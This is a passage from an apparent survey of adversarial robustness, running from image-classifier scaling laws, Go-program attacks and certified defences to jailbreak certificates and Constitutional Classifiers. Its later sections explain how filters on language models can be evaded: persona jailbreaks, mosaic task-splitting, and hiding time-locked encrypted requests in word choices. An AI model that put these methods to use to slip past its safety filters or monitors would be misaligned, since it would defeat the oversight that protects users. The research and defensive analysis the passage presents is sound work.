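The 2024 record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether CIFAR-10 remained unsolved merely because nobody had trained on a large enough scale. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted the results to a formula:

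loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E is unaffected by the size of either, though better synthetic images lower it.

According to the formula, earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. Bartoldson and colleagues used it to train a 79-million-parameter network. With the same amount of computing, it beat the previous record-holder in their comparison, a 267-million-parameter network, by about one percentage point. Their largest run, with over 10²¹ operations, reached 73.71 per cent.

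Its longer-range predictions are less encouraging. Even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality, accuracy under attack would level off near 90 per cent. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the record run, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of the time. This is partly because adversarial training runs a ten-step search for every image, which makes each round take about nine times as much computation as a round of ordinary training.

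To find out why the curve flattens, the researchers looked at the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which their best network failed. Three members of the team classified the attacked versions and got about 64 per cent right on average. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46 per cent, close to the predicted ceiling.

Some of the attacked images no longer showed what their labels claimed. On such tiny pictures, a change of 8 levels per value can blur a horse beyond recognition or make it look like another animal. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, and in 39 per cent of those the network and most of the human judges made the same wrong choice. No model should be expected to keep the original label for these. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49 per cent and the human estimate to 96.46 per cent.

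The human figures are rough because all three judges worked on the study and the attack targeted the network rather than them. The predicted ceiling is also extrapolated over about nine orders of magnitude from a single family of networks, so a more efficient training method or a different architecture could change it. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that scaling up the existing approach will close the gap by itself. Whether some errors are unavoidable for any model is a separate, theoretical dispute.

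### Changes the training did not cover

Mądry's formula protects against changes in the set S, but an attacker may make others. In the 2017 experiments, the robust digit classifier's accuracy fell sharply once the attacker could change pixels by slightly more than the 0.3 used in training. An attacker can also rotate the image, shift its colours, or make a few large changes instead of many small ones.

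*MultiRobustBench* (2023) tested 16 defended models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Average robustness across the attacks had improved over time. But when the attacker could choose the most damaging of the 180 combinations for each model, every model did worse than random guessing. That test is severe because it includes some strong distortions, but real attackers can choose which attack to use. In a smaller retest, *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness on leading CIFAR-10 models. Talluri works alone and developed the testing software himself, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

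A defender can add more kinds of change to S but still has to think of them beforehand, and the inner search then has to cover them all.

Robustness to small changes has also not carried over to the large commercial models that people now use on pictures. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, attacked GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2, among others, without access to their internals. They ran plain PGD on several public image-reading networks at once, altering a picture slightly so that the networks represented it as a different picture. The commercial models misread it too. In hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or accept sexual images, the success rate ranged from 22 to 100 per cent across six models.

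These attacks can work without making the model break any rule. In one example, a user asks whether a medicine is safe during pregnancy, and the assistant mistakes the product in the photograph for a different one and answers that it is safe. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't prevent this. Zhang and colleagues also point out that an attacker could test several versions of a picture in private and post only the one that works, so the real success rates could be higher.

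### Retrained and redesigned Go programs

Go is a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them, and the best programs play far better than any human. In 2023 researchers trained an opponent that beat one of the strongest, KataGo, in 97 per cent of games. The opponent was otherwise a weak player, but it won by getting KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and misjudge the danger to the group until it was too late. People can learn this "cyclic" attack, and can easily teach a beginner to defend against it.

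Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because the attacker can only make legal moves, the program is already superhuman, and playing robustly should not conflict with playing well when the only aim is to win. Their attackers could query the program's network as often as they liked but could not read its weights.

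KataGo's developers had been using one of the defences since December 2022, starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The retrained program became very good at beating the original attacker. But Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against it, and one exploited a different weakness: KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones for no reason, and the rules then forbade it to recapture. In February 2024 the developers added positions from this "gift" attack and a newer cyclic attack to the training. Another cyclic attack, with a bigger ring, beat the version released that May.

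For the next defence, the researchers trained KataGo and an attacker against each other over nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until it stopped improving, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95 per cent of games against each attacker it trained against, and the final version could also beat all the earlier attackers. But it lost to new attackers, including one that had never played any of the intermediate versions.

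| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

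KataGo is superhuman even when it searches only 64 positions per move, so all of these losses are by a very strong player. The attacks also needed far less computing than training the program did: 6 per cent as much for the gift attack, and under 5 per cent for the attack in the last row.

The remaining defence was to change the network's design. The original network analysed the board through small overlapping patches, which might have made it bad at judging a ring that spans the whole board. Tseng's team trained a new program built on a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Cyclic attacks beat that program too, so the researchers now suspect that the weakness comes from training these programs against copies of themselves.

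The program that went through nine rounds of training was harder to beat than the original when it searched many positions, and the separately trained attacker had little success against it in that setting. But most of the successful attacks were variations on the one the defenders already knew about. To a human, these variations differed only in details, such as the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and the program had to learn each one separately.

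Adversarial training may work better on images because the possible attacks are easier to cover. Every batch includes new attacks from a set that PGD searches well, whereas the Go program trained against only nine opponents, each of which took a long time to train. Tseng and colleagues identify the two main gaps as too little variety in the training attacks and poor generalisation from each attack. Training a language model against jailbreaks is closer to the Go case, because each attack takes a lot of work to find and the number of possible variations is enormous.

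### Proof by adding noise

Even the most thorough inner search can show only that one particular attack failed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a way to prove that every attack within a certain distance of the input must fail.

The method wraps an existing classifier in a vote. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, independently for every colour value. If the top answer has probability p and the input is on a scale from 0 to 1, no change shorter than

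R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome of the vote. The length of a change is its Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because 90 per cent of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

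The proof rests on how little an attacker can shift a cloud of noisy copies. When the attacker changes the image by δ, the whole cloud moves by δ but still overlaps the old one a good deal. Cohen and colleagues ask which classifier, among all those that give the top answer on a share p of the original cloud, would do worst on the shifted one. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Even that classifier gives the original answer with probability

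Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ| / σ ).

In the example, a change of length 0.4 leaves the top answer with at least 68 per cent of the vote. At 0.64 the guaranteed share falls to 50 per cent, and beyond that the answer could change. If there are more than two classes and the runner-up has probability q, the radius R is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which is at least as large. The proof assumes nothing about the underlying classifier, so it applies to networks of any size or design. No larger radius can be proved from p and q alone, because for any change longer than R, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different answer.

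Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from a finite number of noisy copies and uses a high-confidence lower bound. The number of copies therefore limits the certified radius. If 1,000 copies all give the same answer, the defender can be 95 per cent confident that p is at least 0.997, and with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is 1.37. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises only to about 2.0.

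A radius of 0.64 is small. A colour image 224 pixels square has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An attacker who spreads a change of length 0.64 evenly can therefore move each value by only 0.0017, or 0.42 of one grey level out of 255. Changing every value by 8 levels, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, would be a change of length about 12 on an image this size, 19 times the certified radius.

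Cohen and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet, a set of full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly with a proof of robustness at the stated radius. The last column converts the radius into grey levels, assuming the change is spread evenly across the image.

| Radius | σ | Correct on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Evenly spread change |
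|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0.3 levels |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% | 0.7 levels |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% | 1.3 levels |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% | 2.0 levels |

If the defender chooses a larger σ, the added noise makes larger radii possible but also destroys detail that the classifier needs.

Other certificates come from analysing the network itself. Exact methods use logic or optimisation software to decide whether any permitted change would alter the answer, but in 2019 they could not handle networks with more than about 100,000 internal values. Faster methods trace the set of permitted inputs through the network one layer at a time, using easily computed outer limits, but they sometimes fail to certify a safe input.

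RobustBench lists one network with a proof of this sort. It has only five layers and classifies 44.73 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The proof guarantees that 32.24 per cent of the images will still be classified correctly after any change of up to 8/255, and AutoAttack leaves 32.64 per cent correct, so the true figure must lie between the two. For the record-holder, the 73.71 per cent is only an upper limit, which a better attack could lower. At this limit on changes, getting a nearly exact figure has so far meant accepting a much weaker model.

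### What a certificate settles

For a certified image, the contest within the stated limit is over. It doesn't matter whether the attacker has read the model, knows the method or invents a new kind of search next year. No other defence covered so far offers this, and it meets the strictest standard for keeping pace. (For randomised smoothing there remains a small chance, which the defender sets in advance, that the sampling was misleading.)

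An attacker can still go outside the limit, for example by turning a photograph a few degrees. This changes many of its values far more than any radius in the table allows, though people would see the same object. A certificate also applies to only one image, and even at the smallest radius 51 per cent of ImageNet images had no certified correct answer. An attacker who is free to choose a starting image will choose one of those. The proof guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can also be certified.

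The software that produces a proof can also be faulty. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a test suite that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### Attempts to certify language models

A certificate needs a measure of distance between inputs and a clear definition of a wrong answer, and image classification has both. For text, researchers can count how many characters or words have changed, but two requests with no words in common may mean the same thing. A proof about jailbreaks also has to rely on a fallible judge to decide which replies are harmful.

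The noise also has to be different, because adding 0.3 to a word means nothing. SmoothLLM, which *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) describes as the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, makes N copies of a prompt and randomly replaces some of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, and the system goes with the majority. If each copy has probability α of not producing a jailbreak, the probability that the defence holds is

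Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)^(N − t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the defence holds 99.4 per cent of the time. With α = 0.4, it holds 37 per cent of the time, so the vote then makes matters worse than a single altered copy would.

Everything therefore depends on α. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calculates it by assuming that the attack is a string attached to the request and is "k-unstable", meaning that it stops working once k or more of its characters change. This is plausible for the meaningless strings that gradient searches produce, which are often fragile, but much less so for a jailbreak in plain language, since a persuasive story is still persuasive with a few typing errors. An attacker who knows about the defence can write a plain-language jailbreak instead.

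*Towards Realistic Guarantees* loosens the assumption that the string fails every time after k changes, allowing a probability ε that the attack still works. This fits real attacks better but weakens the proof. The defender has to estimate ε from data, and an estimate made on known attacks need not hold for a new attack built to survive more changes. The guarantee therefore loses much of the image certificate's strength, which was that it covered unseen attacks.

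*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead deletes random parts of the user's query, leaving the developer's instructions and formatting intact. Deletion can support a guarantee that does not depend on how fragile the attack is, because an altered word has no effect on a copy that omits it. However, the guarantee covers only a limited number of altered words. Suppose each copy keeps 20 words out of 100. A single altered word appears in 20 per cent of the copies, so any verdict that had more than 70 per cent of the vote will survive. Three altered words appear in 49 per cent of the copies, so only a nearly unanimous verdict is safe. With four, the figure is 60 per cent and no guarantee remains. Keeping fewer words would allow the guarantee to cover more alterations, but the model would have to judge the request from less of it. Wrapping a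 harmful question in a page of invented context changes far more than four words, so the guarantee in this example would not cover it.

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) proposes a more recent defence that works with closed models, since it needs only to send prompts and read replies. The paper also gives a mathematical analysis meant to apply to smoothing defences in general. Its developers report that the defence resists both established and adaptive jailbreaks, but their own adaptive tests may be as incomplete as the tests of the image defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

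## Arguments that full robustness is impossible, and the replies

Certificates cover only small changes, and even the best adversarially trained model misclassifies about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images under attack. Several researchers have tried to prove that no method could do much better. Each proof makes assumptions about the data, the model or the attacker that may not hold for a real system. Most also show only that a successful attack exists, not that an attacker could find it with reasonable effort.

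### Small error regions in high dimensions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network on an artificial task, telling which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and shared a centre, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient attack that moved points along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of only 0.18. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

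A point on the inner sphere has 500 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. Suppose a model misclassifies only the points whose first coordinate exceeds 0.104. These points form a cap around one pole and make up 1 per cent of the sphere, because 0.104 is 2.33 times 0.045 and 1 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. A typical point has a first coordinate near zero, so it needs to move only about 0.10 to reach the cap, while two random points are about 1.41 apart.

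The argument then depends on an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about how closely a region of a given size must approach everything else. Of all the error regions of a given size, a cap is the farthest from the average point. Whatever the shape of a model's errors, the average distance to the nearest one is therefore at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where μ is the share of the sphere that the model misclassifies, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the certified radius. Cutting the errors from 1 per cent to one in a million only doubles the distance, from 0.10 to 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained three different network designs, and all came close to this limit.

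The proof assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly and that the model makes some errors. A program that measures a point's distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15 makes no errors, and no change smaller than 0.15 can fool it. Gilmer's team trained a simpler network, better suited to the task, that also learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes how to build a nearly perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data by comparing the distances between points.

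A given error rate limits robustness less for real images than for the sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1 per cent of the images but lay at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of only 1.3, so its error rate alone cannot explain its vulnerability. Gilmer and colleagues add that even if a limit like the sphere's held for real data, defence would still be possible but would require models that make fewer ordinary errors.

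Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a broader result that also covers images whose values lie between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images. The share of that class's images that the classifier either gets wrong already or gets wrong after some change of length ε is at least

1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

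U is the class's highest density, relative to a density of 1 for images spread evenly over all possibilities. For a class spread evenly over half of all possible images, U would be 2, and a change of length 1 would be enough for at least 99.9 per cent of its images. On a 224-by-224-pixel colour picture, that can mean changing each value by only 0.7 of a grey level.

But most possible images look like static, and real photographs occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Suppose each of the 784 pixels in a class of digits stays within half of its possible range and is otherwise unrestricted. U is then 2⁷⁸⁴, and the formula does not guarantee that an attack exists until ε exceeds 9, which is enough to change every pixel by a third of its full range. Real digits are even more concentrated, because neighbouring pixels tend to match. The formula also does not guarantee an attack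 at the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 per value, whatever U is.

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the complexity of images affects robustness more than the number of pixels does. Enlarging a digit by repeating its pixels adds dimensions, but they prove that the digit stays as hard to attack, relative to its size. CIFAR-10 pictures contain about as many values as digits enlarged to 56 pixels square, yet their classifiers are much easier to fool, even after adversarial training. The researchers call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

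Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, point out that people recognise images quite robustly, so the impossibility results cannot apply to every kind of data. They prove that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must have nearly all its examples in a region of very small volume. This is because almost all of a high-dimensional shape's volume lies near its surface. In 500 dimensions, reducing a ball's radius by a tenth leaves about 10⁻²³ of its volume. Examples near the surface of a class's region are easy to push out, so the safe ones must lie in the tiny volume further in.

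They also prove a partial converse. If each class occupies its own small region and the regions are far enough apart, a classifier that assigns every point within ε of a region to that region's class is robust. For example, they pack one class tightly around a single point on a sphere. The class's density has no upper limit there, so Shafahi's theorem does not apply, and a flat boundary separates the classes robustly.

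The two results are compatible because Shafahi assumes bounded densities. Photographs probably fit Pal's description better than Shafahi's. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, also treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classification is impossible. However, Pal's proof does not in general show how to build the classifier. Pal's team built one only for data near flat, low-dimensional surfaces, and tested it mainly on digits.

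### The cost in accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that in a simple setting a classifier cannot be both highly accurate and robust. In this setting, each data point has one strong feature, which usually matches the correct label, and many weak features, which are each slightly correlated with it.

Suppose the label is +1 or −1, one strong feature matches it 95 per cent of the time, and each of 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and gives the right label 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by 0.06 can shift that average from +0.03 to −0.03, so a classifier that relies on it is wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. A classifier that uses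 only the strong feature resists the attack but is never more than 95 per cent accurate.

The proof assumes that the attacker can move each weak feature by at least the distance between the two classes' averages, and that the classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real image classes overlap. For each test image, they found the closest training image with a different label and measured the largest difference between the two in any single pixel value.

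| Image set | Usual limit on the attack | Smallest gap between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Larger photographs (part of ImageNet) | 0.005 | 0.224 |

The gaps between training images of different classes were similar, apart from a few duplicated or very noisy pictures. If any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust to every change smaller than r, because the changed image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods rather than the task itself.

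This reply answers the argument from overlapping classes, but it doesn't show that anyone can reach perfect robustness. Building the ideal classifier requires knowing every image a class could contain, while real classifiers are trained on only a sample. Images from different classes may also be closer together than those in the sample. Bartoldson and colleagues found that changes of 8/255 made some CIFAR-10 animals look like other animals, which suggests that a few images are near a real boundary between classes.

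Practice fell short in Yang's experiments because a network's robustness on its training images mostly failed to carry over to new ones. After adversarial training, the network classified 93 per cent of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly under attack, but only 44 per cent of new images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised a related method's score on new images from 48.6 to 52.3 per cent. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also identifies generalisation as the main difficulty and stresses the amount of training data. The CIFAR-10 records since 2017 support this view, because accuracy on attacked and unaltered images has risen together.

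### The cost in size

A network with enough parameters can fit almost any set of labels, but may do so with a function that changes very steeply between examples. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a limit on how smooth a network of a given size can be. They measure steepness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a model that fits its training data closely must have a Lipschitz constant of at least

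L = √(nd / p),

where n is the number of training examples, d the number of dimensions and p the number of parameters. Merely fitting n examples takes about n parameters, whereas fitting them smoothly takes about n × d. For the 60,000 training digits, each with 784 pixels, a network with 60,000 parameters would have a steepness of at least about 28. Bringing that down to about 1 would take 47 million parameters.

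The proof is a counting argument. A smooth function of many variables gives nearly the same output on almost all inputs, so it is unlikely to match labels that are partly random. If the inputs have d variables, the chance that a particular function of steepness L fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Models with p parameters can represent only about exp(p) meaningfully different functions, so probably none of them fits unless p is at least nd/L².

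The law assumes that smooth functions of the inputs behave this way, that the labels contain noise, that the parameters are not enormous, and that the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow. A trainer can avoid the last condition by stopping before the model starts to fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which this helped. The law still applies to a small network trained to copy the behaviour of a large robust one. Later work, including *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), extends the law to more kinds of data, such as examples that depend on the ones before them.

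Applying the law to real images requires guessing their effective dimension, because images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke assume 15 to 150 dimensions for the digits, which gives a minimum of 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10 to 90 per cent at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95 per cent at around 3 million. The estimate is therefore somewhat high, but better than the old rule of one parameter per example. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimate a minimum of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They call this discussion "highly speculative".

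The law sets a minimum size for a robust network, but a network above that size may still not be robust. On CIFAR-10, size does not seem to have been the main limit, since Bartoldson and colleagues beat a much larger network with a smaller one trained on more data. The law also concerns inputs that can change by small amounts, such as pixels, so it does not apply directly to a chatbot that reads only text.

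### Behaviours that training suppresses but does not remove

For language models, the impossibility arguments rely on probability and cryptography instead of distance. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves, within a particular mathematical framework, that if a model gives a behaviour any probability, however small, there are prompts that bring it out, and longer prompts can make it more likely. Training that makes harmful answers rarer without removing them is therefore not safe against an attacker who chooses the prompt.

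The paper connects this result with jailbreaks that get a model to act as a malicious persona. Longer prompts could make these jailbreaks more likely to work. Suppose a model starts with odds of a million to one against continuing as that persona, and each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely to come from the persona as from a harmless speaker. Each sentence doubles the odds in the persona's favour, so after 20 sentences they are about even. If further training made the starting odds a billion to one against, the attacker would need only ten more sentences.

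Deployed models meet the premise about probability, since they normally give every possible text a nonzero probability. Each added sentence may not keep shifting the odds, however, because a model may treat a suspicious prompt as a reason to refuse. The theorem applies to the model alone, so a separate filter could still block the prompt or the answer. A company can also limit prompt length, though modern chatbots accept very long prompts. The theorem proves that a successful prompt exists but gives no method for finding it, although people have found many persona jailbreaks without one.

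### Forbidden results from permitted parts

A filter that reads a model's answers has to determine what they mean. *LLM Censorship* (2023) argues that this is impossible in general, because a model that follows instructions can be told to express its answer in another form. It also argues that the problem can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves it in every case. For example, no filter can correctly tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever delete a file.

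Undecidability is a weak obstacle in practice, because a filter doesn't have to classify every possible text correctly. It can block any text it cannot classify, though this means refusing some harmless requests. An attacker benefits from undecidability only if the filter lets such text through.

The same paper's other argument, called mosaic prompting, is harder to rebut. An attacker splits a forbidden task into permitted ones and combines the answers. For example, a fraudster could ask for a polite email reminding staff to renew their passwords, then a web page with a login form, then help with sending bulk mail. Ordinary companies need all three. A filter that checks each request separately and allows these requests for honest users must also allow them for the fraudster.

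Many deployed systems meet these premises at least partly. A company can examine all the requests from one account together, but the fraudster can spread them over several accounts or companies. The attack takes few queries because it doesn't involve searching for strange inputs. However, the attacker must know how to divide the task and reassemble the parts, and a novice attempting something technically difficult may not.

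### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that there are language models that no prompt filter can protect if it runs much faster than the model. The filter may query the model during training but cannot use the model's internals once deployed. The attacker disguises a harmful request so that the model has enough computing time to recover it but the filter does not.

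The hiding place is a time-lock puzzle, which takes a fixed amount of work to solve. The solver has to square a number r repeatedly, t times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. Suppose n = 33, r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who doesn't know the factors of n has to do all ten squarings, getting 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and finally 16. The attacker chose n and knows that it is 3 × 11, so they can take a shortcut. They divide 2¹⁰ by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20, which leaves a remainder of 4, and then calculate 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a large t, the attacker still gets the answer quickly, while anyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help.

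The attacker encrypts the harmful request, using the puzzle's answer as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking prompt. A text generator normally picks each word at random from several likely ones. The attacker uses the encrypted data, which look just as random, to make those choices instead. If "large" and "big" were equally likely, for example, "large" could stand for 0 and "big" for 1. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot tell such a prompt from an innocent one. The model recovers the data from the word choices, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

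The premise about speed is realistic, since a filter is useful partly because it takes less computation to run than the model. The premise about the model is much less realistic, because the model has to decode the word choices and obey the hidden request, and an ordinary chatbot has no routine for this unless someone builds it in. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but they argue that weaknesses which first looked artificial in cryptography have often led to real attacks. The theorem applies most directly to a buyer who puts a filter around a model from a supplier they don't trust. If the supplier and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter more powerful than the model fails, and proving this requires weaker cryptographic assumptions. A company that guards its own model can let the filter read the model's internals, which the theorem does not cover.

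An output filter has the advantage of seeing the answer. Ball and colleagues prove that it can fail too, even if it is more powerful than the model, but only when harm is hard to recognise from the text. A complicated business plan, for example, might subtly recommend excluding certain clients. They concede that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Instructions for a weapon have to be clear enough for the user to follow, so a filter can often recognise them too, unless the user has asked for them to be encoded.

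A filter might also rewrite every prompt, which could destroy a message hidden in the choice of words. Ball and colleagues show that an attacker could instead hide the message using a watermark, a statistical mark designed to survive editing. The attack works only if the watermark can withstand the filter's edits, and they note that fully provable watermarks do not yet exist.

They conclude from these results that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. This follows from the proofs as a claim about guarantees that hold for every possible model. The proofs do not show that a given filter will fail on a given chatbot, which has to be tested.

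### Whether an attacker can find what exists

Shafahi and colleagues list computational hardness among the ways a defender might escape their theorem, because an attack that exists may take too long to find. Finding the nearest error of a neural network is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it quickly for every network. This gives defenders limited protection, because an attacker needs only one network to fail and can accept any error that is close enough. On Gilmer's spheres, 20 million random tests found no errors, but a gradient search of at most 1,000 steps per starting point found them regularly.

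Some proofs also address how adversarial examples can be found. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites earlier results showing that gradient descent finds them in certain networks with random weights, in some cases in a single step. Those networks are untrained, so the proofs do not apply directly to deployed ones, but experience with trained image classifiers suggests that adversarial examples can be found there too. Gradient masking made them seem hard to find, but attackers succeeded after changing their method.

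Computational hardness can also work against the defender. Yang and colleagues cite a constructed problem in which finding a classifier that is both robust and accurate takes far more computation than finding one that is only accurate. This is consistent with Pal's theorem, which shows that a robust classifier exists but not that anyone can train it in a reasonable time.

Cryptography shows that a model can have errors that an attacker cannot exploit. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues affects almost every input, but nobody can trigger it without the secret key. A defender would want all of a model's errors to be that well hidden, but someone deliberately designed the backdoor to require a key. Ordinary errors come from training and have no such protection.

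A more practical use of hardness is to make each attempt require more computation. In the early 1990s, researchers proposed deterring spam by making senders solve a computational puzzle for every message. A company could require the same for each query to its model. If each puzzle took ten seconds, someone who asks 20 questions a day would need about three minutes of computing, while the 660,000 queries in AISI's search against Constitutional Classifiers would need 76 days. An attacker could divide that work among many processors, and the puzzles would barely slow a transfer attack.

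## Guard classifiers and how long they hold

Companies pay people to attack their filters because they cannot determine by proof how well a given filter works. Anthropic has published two rounds of results for Constitutional Classifiers, which guard some of its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Building the filter

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the developers start with a "constitution", a written list of rules that sorts subjects into permitted and forbidden. High-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. The permitted list matters because a classifier trained only on forbidden material would tend to block anything that mentions a chemical.

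A language model without safety training then writes large numbers of requests and answers in each category. Other programs translate them, reword them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. The developers add harmless requests from other sources and fine-tune language models on the whole collection. If a new danger appears, they can write a rule for it and generate examples without waiting for real attacks to appear in their logs.

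The system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates, after each token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The system can't wait for the complete answer because chatbot users expect text to appear immediately. The output classifier doesn't receive the prompt, so the developers also train the input classifier to block prompts that ask the model to answer in coded language.

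A stricter threshold catches more attacks but refuses more ordinary requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A strict threshold might catch 98 of them but refuse 1 per cent of ordinary requests, or about 10,000. A looser one might catch 90 and refuse 0.05 per cent, or about 500. In both cases, most refused requests are harmless. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers. They chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks in a test set while keeping extra refusals within fixed limits, such as half a percentage point on ordinary conversations of several turns.

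### The 2025 tests

Anthropic first tested a very strict prototype. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning here one technique that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. About 183 active participants, who knew how the system was designed, spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports covered all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One report seemed to, but a software error had let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the response.

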